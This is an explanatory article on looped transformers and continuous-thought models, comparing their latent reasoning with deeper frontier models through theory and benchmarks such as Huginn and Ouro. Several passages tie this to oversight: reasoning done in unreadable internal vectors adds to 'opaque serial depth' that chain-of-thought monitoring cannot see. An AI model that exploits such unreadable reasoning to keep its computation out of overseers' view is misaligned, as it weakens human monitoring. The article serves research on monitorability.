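# Looped Transformers and Continuous Thoughts as Small Models of Latent Reasoning

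## How looped transformers and continuous thoughts add steps of computation

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass the text so far through a stack of layers to predict the next token. A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, runs its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it makes that prediction. A model trained with continuous thoughts adds computation by feeding the vector from the end of one pass back in as its next input, at the point where an ordinary model would write a token. Both are forms of latent reasoning, which is multi-step reasoning in a model's internal vectors rather than in text.

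Most published looped transformers and continuous-thought models are small, with between under a million and a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), and researchers can examine the internals of many of them. The largest commercial models, usually called frontier models, also do some reasoning that they never write down, but outsiders cannot inspect their internals. The small models can serve as proxies for the large ones only if the unwritten reasoning of a small looped model resembles what a frontier model does before each word, rather than being a different mechanism that happens to give similar answers. This matters for safety because developers oversee their models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) attributes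 the value of that practice to a limit of the transformer, which can carry out long chains of reasoning only through the text it writes.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is all the computation a model does to produce one token. It starts by turning every token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then takes these vectors through the layers in order. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The layer equations in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, by Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), have this shape:

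$$A = X + \text{attention}(X)$$
$$X_{\text{next}} = A + \text{feedforward}(A)$$

Both lines add to what was already there. Each position therefore has one running vector, called the residual stream, which goes from the bottom of the stack to the top, and every layer reads it and adds to it. Layer 9, for example, works on the accumulated contributions of layers 1 to 8.

Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 3 can't use a result computed in layer 9. A pass can do a lot of computation in parallel because each layer processes all positions at once, but steps that depend on one another have to happen in successive layers, and the number of layers is fixed.

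Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this exact with a measure from complexity theory. They break the network down into elementary operations that combine at most two numbers. The serial depth is then the length of the longest path from input to output, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Adding up *n* numbers costs only about log₂ *n* steps, because the pairs can be added simultaneously. For Google's open Gemma 3 models they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion one, at the longest input each model accepts. Going by those bounds, 27 times the parameters comes with only about 2.6 times the depth. (These are steps of arithmetic. A single step of what anyone would call reasoning uses up a great many of them.)

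### Five lookups in a row

A small example shows where the limit bites. The prompt contains a table of arrows,

A→F, B→D, C→A, D→E, E→C, F→B

and the question: start at B and follow the arrows five times. The path is B, D, E, C, A, F, so the answer is F. This is a multi-hop task, one whose answer takes several lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before.

Suppose each layer of a model has 10 million parameters. The first layer takes in the question, the last turns the result into an answer, and each layer in between does exactly one hop. A model with three layers can do only one hop, so it stops at D. A model with seven layers can do five hops and reaches F. Alternatively, a model can store three layers and run the middle one five times.

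| Model | Layers stored | Layers run | Parameters | Hops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 3 | 3 | 30 million | 1 | D (wrong) |
| Deeper | 7 | 7 | 70 million | 5 | F |
| Looped, 5 iterations | 3 | 7 | 30 million | 5 | F |

The looped model has only as many parameters as the shallow model but performs as much computation as the deeper one. Unlike the seven-layer model, it also needs a way to stop at the right iteration. If each iteration simply followed one arrow, eight iterations would take it past F to E. To prevent this, either the residual stream must store the number of hops left along with the current letter, or something outside the loop must end it.

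One hop per layer is a convenient assumption, but a model can sometimes use fewer layers than hops. This particular table forms a ring of six letters, so five hops forward end at the same letter as one hop backward, and a model could get F from a single lookup by finding the letter that points to B. More generally, if every row of the table can attend to every other row, each row can look up its successor's successor. Repeating this turns one-hop arrows into two-hop arrows and then four-hop arrows, so five hops fit into three layers. Giannou and colleagues cite earlier work in which shallow transformers learned exact shortcuts for simulating certain simple machines, using fewer layers than the machine had steps, though such shortcuts probably do not exist for every machine. A looped model doesn't have to do one hop per iteration either, even though its weights repeat. *Shared Weights, Selected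 Computations* (2026) points out that the same weights can carry out different operations on different iterations, because the vector that enters the block is different each time.

### The loop as equations

The version of the design that most later work refers to comes from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has three parts: a prelude *P* of ordinary layers, a core *R* that repeats, and a coda *C* of ordinary layers that produces the output. With *x* for the text and *T* for the number of iterations:

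$$e = P(x)$$
$$s_0 = \text{random noise}$$
$$s_t = R(e, s_{t-1}) \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T$$
$$\text{next-token probabilities} = C(s_T)$$

The number of parameters is the sum of those in *P*, *R* and *C*, and does not depend on *T*. The total computation is that of *P*, plus *T* times that of *R*, plus that of *C*. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) expresses this in layers. A model with *p* layers in the prelude, *k* in the core and *l* in the coda stores *p + k + l* layers and runs *p + kT + l*. Huginn, Geiping and colleagues' model, stores 8 layers and runs 132 at 32 iterations.

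The core receives *e*, the processed input, again at every iteration. Geiping and colleagues explain this by analogy with gradient descent, the standard method of improving a solution through small repeated corrections, each of which uses the data again. In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained looped models to fit a straight-line relationship from examples in the prompt. When they left out the repeated input, the error soon grew once the loop ran longer than it had in training. When they included it, the model settled into a fixed point, a state that another iteration barely changes, which is one solution to the problem of overshooting F. The random starting state has a related purpose, because it encourages the model to learn a loop that reaches the same state wherever it starts.

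Looping mainly saves memory for weights and does not reduce computation. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that the time per token grows with *T*, because each iteration has to wait for the previous one, and that so does the memory for the cache, which stores attention results for reuse from token to token. Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, compares a conventional 44-layer model with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. Nanbeige4.2-3B has about half the layer parameters but needs the same amount of computation and cache memory. When its developers tried letting the two rounds share a cache, the model got worse.

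### Loops, thoughts, tokens and shared weights

The three-layer model that got stuck at D can also get further by writing down intermediate results, as commercial reasoning models routinely do. If it writes "D", the next forward pass starts with D in the text and gets to E, and after five passes the model has reached F. This is called written reasoning, or chain of thought. Each pass has no more serial depth than before, but it can now build on the tokens that earlier passes wrote, which a person can also read. Each token carries little information, at most 16 bits for a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the size of Huginn's.

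A continuous thought replaces that token with the hidden state itself, the vector of thousands of numbers at the top of the stack. The best-known method of this kind is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues published in 2024. The model still makes the five passes, and each thought takes up a place in the sequence as a token would, whereas a loop finishes all its iterations before the sequence grows. But the passes no longer produce tokens that somebody could read along the way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat continuous thoughts as unreadable in their calculations, though they grant that this is not settled. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines them as unreadable, so by its measure a string of such thoughts adds to a model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation the model can carry out without passing through something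 a person can read.

A model can use these methods together. For example, a looped model can write out its reasoning like any other model, and Raschka stresses that looping only gives it more computation before each token.

Weight sharing is harder to distinguish from looping. ALBERT, a language model from around 2020, uses one set of weights for all its layers, and *Looped World Models* (2026) counts it among the forerunners of looped models. It technically meets the definition of a looped model, but its designers kept the number of layers typical for the time and shared weights to save parameters, so it runs no more steps than the unshared model it replaces. If the middle five layers of the seven-layer model above shared weights, that model would perform the same operations as the looped model at five iterations. Sharing weights adds steps relative to a model with the same number of parameters,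 but only saves parameters relative to a model of the same depth. Claims about latent reasoning need the comparison at equal parameters, and they are more interesting when *T* can change after training, which a fixed-depth design does not allow.

### From adaptive computation time to looped language models

Graves (2016) had already explored this idea with recurrent networks in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. These networks read a sequence one element at a time and normally update their state once per element. Graves let them update it several times per element, always with the same weights, and added a halting unit that outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each update. The network stops updating when these numbers add up to 0.99 or more, and a penalty in training discourages extra updates. One test was parity, which means deciding whether a list of up to 64 ones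 and minus ones contains an odd number of ones. Networks limited to a single update were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive computation time and a low enough penalty, the error fell below 5%.

Graves considered using different weights for each update but decided against it because this would confuse the effect of more parameters with the effect of more steps. The case for using small looped models in research depends on keeping those effects separate. In *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) repeated every input a fixed number of times and did as well as the adaptive method on the tasks they studied, which suggests that the gain came from the extra steps rather than from adapting their number.

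*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) brought adaptive halting to transformers. *Looped Actor* (2026) calls its model the first looped transformer. The model applies a single layer repeatedly to all positions at once, and can halt at each position separately. On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short stories, with a separate model trained for each kind, an ordinary transformer had an average error of 15.2% and failed 10 of the 20. The Universal Transformer with halting had an average error of 0.21% and failed none. This gap probably overstates its advantage, because the ordinary transformer overfitted at every setting the researchers tried, which is a different problem from a lack of depth. The Universal Transformer averaged 2.3 iterations on questions that depend on one fact from the story, 3.1 on those that need two and 3.8 on those that need three. The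 number of iterations varied widely (with a standard deviation of 2.2 in the three-fact case), so it tends to rise with the number of facts needed but can't be read as a count of reasoning steps.

The name "looped transformer" became common in 2023 with two papers that took opposite approaches. In one, Giannou and colleagues set the weights by hand instead of training them, and showed that a transformer of at most 13 layers, placed in a loop, can run general computer programs supplied in its input. The number of layers depends on the computation needed for one instruction, not on the length of the program. This establishes what loops can do in principle, but the researchers warn that their construction is unrelated to how people train real language models.

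Yang and colleagues did train their looped model, on fitting functions to examples. A single looped layer with 0.79 million parameters matched an ordinary 12-layer model with 9.48 million, but it needed more than 12 iterations. At 12 iterations, which gave it the same effective depth as the ordinary model, it performed worse, and the researchers settled on 20 for the straight-line task. On that task, at least, 12 passes through one layer were less effective than 12 different layers, a difference that the table for the five-hop example doesn't show.

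### What a proxy has to share with its target

Suppose a researcher studies a small looped model to learn how a large ordinary model handles the five-hop question in a single forward pass. The two models might be similar in three increasingly strict senses.

The weakest similarity is that both models' accuracy changes in the same way as problems get harder. Suppose, for example, that the looped model's accuracy drops off between four and six hops, and that with more iterations the drop comes at a higher number of hops. The large model's accuracy should then drop off in a similar way, and more layers should also move the drop to a higher number of hops. Anyone who can put questions to both models can check this.

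A stronger similarity is that both models produce D, E, C and A as intermediate results, in that order. Checking for this requires access to the hidden states and a readout, which is a method for turning an intermediate hidden state into a guess about the next token. The usual readout is the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a vector from the middle of the computation. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) uses it on Huginn, along with a "coda lens" that uses the model's final layers. A model that uses the backward shortcut would answer correctly on any ring of six letters but fail this check, because it never produces D, E, C or A as intermediate results.

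The strongest grade of similarity requires two models to respond the same way when someone alters their intermediate results. If C is overwritten with B after the third hop, a model that is following the arrows has two hops left to make from B and should answer E. If it still answers F, then C was readable in the model but the model wasn't using it, and the computation was happening elsewhere. Two models that both switch to E show that they both use the intermediate result, which the other tests cannot establish.

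How similar the proxy must be depends on what it is for. Forecasting how many hops a frontier model can manage without writing anything down requires only that the proxy share its pattern of success. Developing a monitoring tool on a small looped model for use on a large one requires much more similarity, probably of all three kinds.

There are three views of how closely small looped models resemble deeper models. The first is that a small looped model can stand in for a deeper one, because the number of dependent steps matters most and iterations add these steps much as extra layers do. The second is that looping is a different mechanism, because weights reused in every iteration learn procedures that a stack of distinct layers doesn't need to learn. The third, based on unconfirmed press reports from September 2026, is that some frontier models have begun to loop too, which would make the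 small models early examples of the same design.

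## The case that a looped small model stands in for a deeper one

Large models usually have more layers than small ones. If the extra layers account for most of their advantage on multi-step problems, a small model that repeats its layers should gain much of the same advantage. But frontier models also store far more facts, and repeating layers adds no capacity to store them. A looped model should therefore come close to a deeper one on problems that mainly require many reasoning steps, but stay behind on those that mainly require knowledge.

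Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that many reasoning problems need a lot of depth but not many parameters. They tested this by training sets of three models: a block of *k* layers run *L* times, the same *k* layers run once, and an ordinary stack of *kL* different layers. The five-hop example uses the same comparison, except that here the looped model repeats its whole stack, with no prelude or coda.

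### Small blocks on artificial tasks

One task was to add up to 32 three-digit numbers and give the total immediately, without writing any intermediate sums. Another was a version of following arrows. The model receives 256 letters drawn from an alphabet of four, looks for the previous occurrence of the last letter, moves to the letter that came right after it, and repeats this up to 32 times. The third task was a set of symbolic arithmetic problems in which each quantity depends on others defined elsewhere in the prompt. The results for a single layer were:

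| Task | One layer, run once | The same layer, looped | Different layers, same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 iterations) | 100.0% (12 layers) |
| 32 hops | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 iterations) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Symbolic arithmetic | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 iterations) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

The first two tasks are so easy for the deeper models that they could hide a moderate difference between looping and stacking. The third is a better test because neither model comes near 100%. The looped model still catches up on it, as its score rises from 52.3% at two iterations to 69.9% at four and 73.2% at eight.

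In the hopping task, both models make 32 hops with six layers' worth of computation, so neither can be doing one hop per layer. They must combine hops, perhaps by the doubling trick that fits five hops into three layers. Their matching accuracy is therefore evidence that looping and stacking give similar capacity, but not that either model visits the intermediate letters in order.

### What a loop can compute in principle

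Saunshi and colleagues also prove that a looped model can simulate an unlooped one exactly. Take an ordinary transformer with *L* layers, of which at most *R* are different from one another. Then there is a single layer that, run *L* times, gives the same output on every input. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the original model stay within some bound, and it adds a dummy token to the input. The single layer also has to be larger than the layers it replaces:

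| | Original layer | Looped layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | *H* | *RH* |
| Hidden units in the feed-forward network | *d*<sub>FF</sub> | *R* × *d*<sub>FF</sub>, plus a term that grows with *L* |
| Width of the residual stream | *d* | *d* + *R* + 2 |

In effect, the looped layer holds all *R* original layers side by side and uses the extra width to track which one to apply at each iteration. For a 24-layer model whose layers all differ, this saves no parameters and takes about 24 times the computation, because every iteration runs all 24 layers. The construction saves parameters only when the original model repeats layers. Looping is therefore a good substitute for depth when a problem can be solved by repeating the same operation, but the theorem doesn't show that the layers of a trained frontier model repeat in this way.

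Conversely, an ordinary transformer can compute whatever a looped one of the same width and effective depth can, because, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) point out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, a loop with a fixed number of iterations is a special case of an ordinary transformer. This is probably the most useful piece of theory for someone using the looped model as a proxy. If a small looped model solves a problem in 40 layers of computation, then 40 ordinary layers are enough to solve it, though a 40-layer model may not learn the same solution, or any.

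Looped transformers can also imitate written reasoning. According to another theorem by Saunshi and colleagues, if an ordinary transformer reaches an answer after writing *m* tokens of reasoning, a looped one with slightly more layers can reach it in *m* iterations without writing any. The looped model receives *m* blank tokens after the prompt and fills in one per iteration, while a counter stops it from changing the rest. The theorem applies when the original always picks its most likely token and the input length is fixed. Each iteration replaces one forward pass, so the loop doesn't reduce the number of reasoning steps.

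Giannou and colleagues hand-built a looped transformer of at most 13 layers that runs general programs. Their simplest machine needs nine layers and has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different line of the program if the result is zero or less. This instruction alone is enough to build a universal computer. The input holds the program, the memory and a scratchpad. In each iteration, the model copies the numbers it needs to the scratchpad, subtracts, writes the result back and moves to the next line.

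The number of iterations a problem needs depends on how many of its steps can be done in parallel. Many problems resemble adding up *n* numbers, which takes only about log₂ *n* parallel rounds. Saunshi and colleagues prove that one layer, looped about log₂ *n* times, can compute the combined effect of *n* operations from any finite group, such as a long series of shuffles of the same few cards. They also show that about log₂ *p* iterations are enough for *p* hops, by converting an unlooped construction from Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024). That paper, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, also proves that ordinary transformers can't do the task with substantially fewer layers.

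Merrill and Sabharwal extend this to two problems that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve at every input length *n*, if some standard conjectures in complexity theory are true. One is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The other is recognising regular languages, which means following a machine with a fixed set of states through a string of symbols. A looped transformer can do both if its number of iterations grows with log *n*. By the same calculation, an ordinary transformer with 32 layers can handle strings of 107 symbols and networks of 128 points. With 80 layers, it can handle strings of 440,000 symbols and networks of 2.1 billion points. By those figures, doubling the length of the string requires four more layers, and doubling the size of the network requires two.

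An 80-layer model has enough depth for much larger versions of these problems than would fit in most prompts, so if it fails on a small network, the cause isn't a lack of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs assume an idealised form of attention restricted to the highest-scoring positions, but when they trained models on hard regular languages, the depth needed closely matched the theory. However, training doesn't always find the algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (2025) studies what models learn by gradient descent on the network problem. It cites earlier work in which transformers had more trouble learning the task as the networks grew.

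### The same comparison in language models

Artificial tasks favour the view that a looped small model can stand in for a deeper one, because their designers chose them to need reasoning steps and almost no knowledge. Saunshi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with language models. Their deep model was an ordinary 24-layer model with a billion parameters, and they trained all the models on 250 billion tokens of the same text. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the shallow and deep models looping closed.

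| | 4 layers | 4 layers, 6 iterations | 24 layers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (error in predicting text, lower is better) | 10.12 | 8.79 | 7.40 | 48% |
| Questions answered from memory | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 52% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 13.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 61% |
| Maths word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 | 77% |
| Reasoning primitives | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 133% |

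The rows fall in the order the view predicts. Looping closes about half the gap on tasks that mostly test knowledge, and more on tasks where the answer has to be worked out. On the "reasoning primitives", the looped model even beats the deep one, with a sixth of the layers. That row deserves less weight than its 133% suggests, because the primitives are tiny puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", and none requires more than one substitution. A model can do well on these and still fail at a chain of ten substitutions.

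A looped model doesn't have to repeat all its layers. When Saunshi and colleagues looped only the middle layers of a 12-layer model, it scored 11.0 on questions answered from memory, close to the 24-layer model's 11.2. Looping all 12 layers gave 9.3. On maths word problems, the full loop did better, scoring 34.3 against 28.3 for the middle loop and 29.3 for the 24-layer model. The two ways of looping differ by six points there, so a difference of a few points between a looped and an unlooped model doesn't mean much.

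They also trained a 24-layer model that was nearly equivalent to a looped one. A penalty during training pulled the weights of each four-layer block towards those of the next, until their cosine similarity was about 0.98 or higher (1 means they point in the same direction). The model's perplexity was 7.38, no worse than the ordinary model's, and it scored 36.4 on maths word problems, compared with 29.3 for the ordinary model. A deep model can evidently do well with layers that nearly repeat, but training without the penalty didn't produce such layers.

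### Huginn

Geiping and colleagues built Huginn to test whether a loop still works at 3.5 billion parameters. The prelude and coda have two layers each and together hold about 1.5 billion parameters. The core has four layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, and the table that turns tokens into vectors has about 0.5 billion. The state that passes between the prelude, core and coda has 5,280 numbers for each position. At the start of each iteration, an adapter joins the state to the prelude's output and compresses the two back to 5,280 numbers, which the core layers then process.

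Each training run used a random number of iterations, about 32 on average. Most draws fell below the average and a few went far above it, so the model had to learn a loop that gives a usable state wherever it stops. To save memory, training adjusted the weights using only the last eight iterations of each run. The training signal therefore never connected iterations more than eight apart, and it did not directly reward computation in iteration 2 that helped only in iteration 30.

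The first two attempts at full-scale training failed. In one, the hidden states at all positions became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state coming into the core, and its predictions were as good after one iteration as after 32. A looped design evidently doesn't guarantee that a model uses its loop. The third attempt used different normalisation and a lower learning rate, and ran for about 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics.

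The scores below are percentages of correct answers on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing scores 25%. The two ARC sets contain school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, OpenBookQA tests elementary science facts, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects.

| Iterations | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
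|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 23.0 | 36.1 | 18.6 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 32.5 | 45.1 | 22.0 | 24.9 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 34.4 | 48.7 | 24.0 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 38.8 | 31.4 |

ARC-Easy gets nearly all its gain in the first eight iterations, whereas OpenBookQA scores no better than guessing until somewhere between 16 and 32. Geiping and colleagues, whose results table is the source of these figures, conclude that easier tasks need fewer iterations. Their example of a task near its peak after eight iterations, HellaSwag, is a poor one because its score rises by another 20 points after that.

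Better evidence comes from ARC-Challenge, where Huginn benefits from more iterations when the prompt gives it more material to work through. Its accuracy levels off after 8 to 12 iterations with no solved examples in the prompt, around 20 with one example, and around 32 with 25 to 50. However, when Huginn could stop as soon as its prediction settled, it stopped an average of 3.5 iterations earlier on high-school mathematics than on moral scenarios, so the time it takes to settle is not a simple measure of how much reasoning a question needs.

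On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Huginn goes from 0% with one iteration to 34.8% with 32, or 42.1% under more lenient marking. In that test, however, it also writes out its working. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* ran GSM8K with the written steps suppressed, and extra iterations couldn't bring the score up to the level that Huginn reaches with them. (The same study looked inside the iterations for hidden reasoning steps and found little evidence of them.)

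The rise in these columns overstates what looping adds, because a model trained to run about 32 iterations will do badly when stopped after one. Geiping and colleagues provide a fairer baseline by training a model with the same layers that passes through the core only once. After training on 180 billion tokens of the same data, this baseline scored 46.4% on ARC-Easy, while the looped model scored 53.6%, or 34.0% when stopped after one iteration. On GSM8K, the baseline scored 1.8% and the looped model 9.0%.

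The researchers say that the loop helps most on hard tasks such as ARC-Challenge and that the two models are more similar on SciQ, which tests recall of science facts. But their figures show a larger gap on SciQ (7.4 points) than on ARC-Challenge (2.2 points). The GSM8K result fits the expected pattern, but overall the comparison separates reasoning from recall much less cleanly than Saunshi and colleagues' table does.

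### Ouro

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest published claim that looping can replace size. Its Ouro models have 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and 2.6 billion in 48, and both run the whole stack four times. Training used 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn's. It began with eight passes through the stack, but the loss kept spiking, so the researchers cut the number to four after 3 trillion tokens. They then made the larger model by duplicating the layers of the smaller one.

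Ouro can decide for itself when to stop, somewhat like Graves's halting networks. After each iteration it makes a complete prediction of the next token, and a small exit gate outputs a number λ between 0 and 1, the probability of stopping now if the model has got this far. The probability of stopping at exactly iteration *t* is then

$$p_t = \lambda_t (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_{t-1})$$

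for the first three iterations, and the fourth gets whatever probability is left. In use, the model stops once these probabilities add up to a threshold that the operator sets.

Training the gate is awkward, because later iterations usually predict better. The gate shifts towards them, they receive more of the training signal, they improve further, and soon the model never stops early. To prevent this, the training objective rewards spreading the probability over several iterations:

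$$\text{loss} = \sum_t p_t \times (\text{prediction error at iteration } t) - \beta \times \text{entropy}(p)$$

In a second stage, the researchers freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only when another iteration noticeably reduces the error. With this gate, Ouro 1.4B scores about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 iterations, compared with 67.4% when it always runs four.

Zhu and colleagues report that the two models match ordinary ones with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. A selection of the scores, with Alibaba's Qwen3 models for comparison:

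| | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

Again the looped models do best in mathematics and fall behind on broad knowledge. But these models differ in much more than looping. Ouro was trained on far less data than Qwen3, which used 36 trillion tokens, but the last stage of Ouro's training drew on more than 20 collections of questions with answers, many with worked solutions. Google's Gemma 3 4B, which isn't looped, also beats Qwen3 8B on MATH500, with a score of 68.6, so a high score there requires neither looping nor a large model. After further training to write long solutions, Ouro 2.6B still beat Qwen3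 8B on olympiad problems (76.4 to 75.3) but scored lower on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students (50.3 to 66.7).

Ouro's gains within MMLU are more informative, since the weights are the same at every iteration count. From one iteration to four, accuracy rises from 31% to 79% on elementary mathematics and from 24% to 58% on formal logic, but only from 36% to 39% on global facts. Running more iterations than in training lowers accuracy. At eight iterations, the 2.6-billion-parameter model that writes out solutions falls from 76.4% to 39.3% on the olympiad problems, so a researcher can't simulate an ever deeper model just by running Ouro for more iterations.

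Zhu and colleagues tested the split between facts and steps directly. Small models of 1 to 40 million parameters, trained to memorise invented biographies, stored about 2 bits of information per parameter with or without looping. On the hardest nested arithmetic expressions, two layers looped six times got 78.0% right, compared with 7.5% for the same two layers run once and 34.8% for 12 different layers. The loop's large lead over the 12 layers fits poorly with the view that a looped model stands in for a deeper one, because the two should have done about equally well if looping and stacking were interchangeable.

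### More iterations are also more computation

The obvious objection is that these comparisons count only parameters, and looping saves parameters without saving computation. With four iterations, Ouro 1.4B uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with over 5 billion parameters, and Ouro 2.6B about as much as one with 10 billion. Both use more than the models they match. Geiping and colleagues estimate that Huginn's training computation per token is close to that of a 32-billion-parameter transformer, yet it performs roughly like the first generation of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. OLMo-7B trained on three times as many tokens, but Huginn still used nearly one and a half times as much total training computation, by a rough count (parameters times tokens).

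| Comparison | Parameters | Computation per token | Training data | Result for the looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers looped 6 times, against 4 layers | Same | More | Same | Better on every group of tasks |
| 4 layers looped 6 times, against 24 layers | Fewer | Same | Same | Worse on knowledge, close on maths, better on primitives |
| Huginn against its twin | Same | More | Same | Better, most clearly on GSM8K |
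| Huginn against OLMo-7B | Half | More | Different, fewer tokens | About equal |
| Ouro against Qwen3 | About a third | More | Different, fewer tokens | Better on some tasks, worse on others |

*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), which adds a new form of reinforcement learning to Ouro 2.6B, concedes the point about computation and calls the result a trade-off between computation and accuracy. It reports 26.7% for Ouro on the 2026 AIME and 3.3% for Qwen3 4B, after a more standard form of reinforcement learning. The competition has only 30 questions, so the gap is eight correct answers against one. Zhu and colleagues measured 51.3% for Qwen3 4B on the 2025 competition, so the conditions of the newer test must have suited that model far less.

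The objection is serious for anyone who wants a model that is cheap to deploy. It matters less for using a looped model as a proxy, because large models also spend far more computation on each token than small ones. A small looped model that needs as much computation as a 10-billion-parameter model can still be a good stand-in for one if it behaves the same way. The case for the proxy would be weaker if looped models fell behind larger ones when depth, computation and data were all equal.

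Two experiments meet that condition in language models. In the billion-parameter comparison by Saunshi and colleagues, the looped model did nearly as well as the ordinary one on maths but worse on facts. In an appendix to the Ouro paper, Zhu and colleagues trained looped and ordinary models of several sizes on the same 20 billion tokens, giving the ordinary models as many distinct layers as the looped ones had in total, counting repeats. The ordinary models scored higher every time, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that looped models outperform larger standard ones trained on the same data. But the margin was small. At about 1.3 billion parameters and four iterations, the looped model scored an average of 2.5 percentage points lower across six general benchmarks, with around a quarter of the layer parameters.

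These experiments don't show whether the gains come from the extra sequential steps or only from the extra computation. Widening a layer also adds computation, but all of it runs in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that width is a very poor substitute for depth on regular languages, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. Width may be a better substitute on ordinary text. Saunshi and colleagues compared only language models of the same width, so we still need a control with fewer, wider layers and the same computation per token.

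## The case that looping is a mechanism of its own

Zhu and colleagues tested small models on nested arithmetic problems, and a model with two layers looped six times scored more than twice as high as one with 12 different layers. Both ran 12 layers of computation, so depth can't explain the gap. One explanation is that reusing weights changes what a model learns, as well as how many parameters it needs.

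Each training update to a looped block changes all its iterations at once. The block has to do something useful with both the rough state it receives early on and the nearly finished one it receives later. The natural operation for it to learn is one that slightly improves any partial answer, so that repeating it refines a single state until there is nothing left to improve. The layers of an ordinary model have separate weights, so the thirtieth layer can learn an operation that no other layer performs and store its own facts. If this is right, a large model works on a hard question by applying many different operations rather than repeating one, and studying a small looped model will teach researchers little about it.

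### A state that settles

Refinement of this kind ends at a fixed point, a state *z*\* that the block returns unchanged:

$$z^* = f(z^*; x)$$

Here *f* is the block and *x* is the input. The simplest way to find a fixed point is to start from some state and keep applying *f* until the state stops changing.

Suppose the task is to find the square root of 10. The answer is a number *z* that equals 10/*z*, so the operation "divide 10 by the current state" has the right fixed point. But repeating it from *z* = 1 gives 10, then 1, then 10 again, and the state never settles. The remedy, called damping, is to move only part of the way at each iteration:

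$$z_{t+1} = \eta f(z_t; x) + (1-\eta) z_t$$

Damping leaves the fixed points where they were. With η = ½, the new state is the average of *z* and 10/*z*:

| Iteration | State without damping | State with damping | Gap between *z* and 10/*z*, relative to 10/*z* (with damping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.659 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.196 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.162 | 0.0001 |

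A rule that stops the loop when the gap falls below 0.1 would stop it at iteration 3, about 1% from the true value. Each state approximates the answer, and running the loop longer does no harm. In the five-hop example, by contrast, D, E, C and A are not approximations to F, and an extra hop makes the result wrong.

The starting point also matters. From *z* = −1, the same procedure converges just as well to −3.162, which is also a fixed point but is the wrong answer if the task requires a positive number. This error can't be detected from the size of the gap.

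### Models built around fixed points

Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced deep equilibrium models in 2019. An ordinary looped model runs for some number of iterations and uses whatever state it ends with. A deep equilibrium model defines its internal representation as the fixed point itself and uses a numerical solver to find it. This also makes training cheaper. Normally, training has to store every iteration and trace errors back through all of them. At an exact fixed point the route no longer matters, and the effect of the weights θ on the result is

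$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and *J* measures how the block's output changes with the state. A common shortcut ignores the factor (*I* − *J*)⁻¹, so that training needs to trace errors through only the last iteration.

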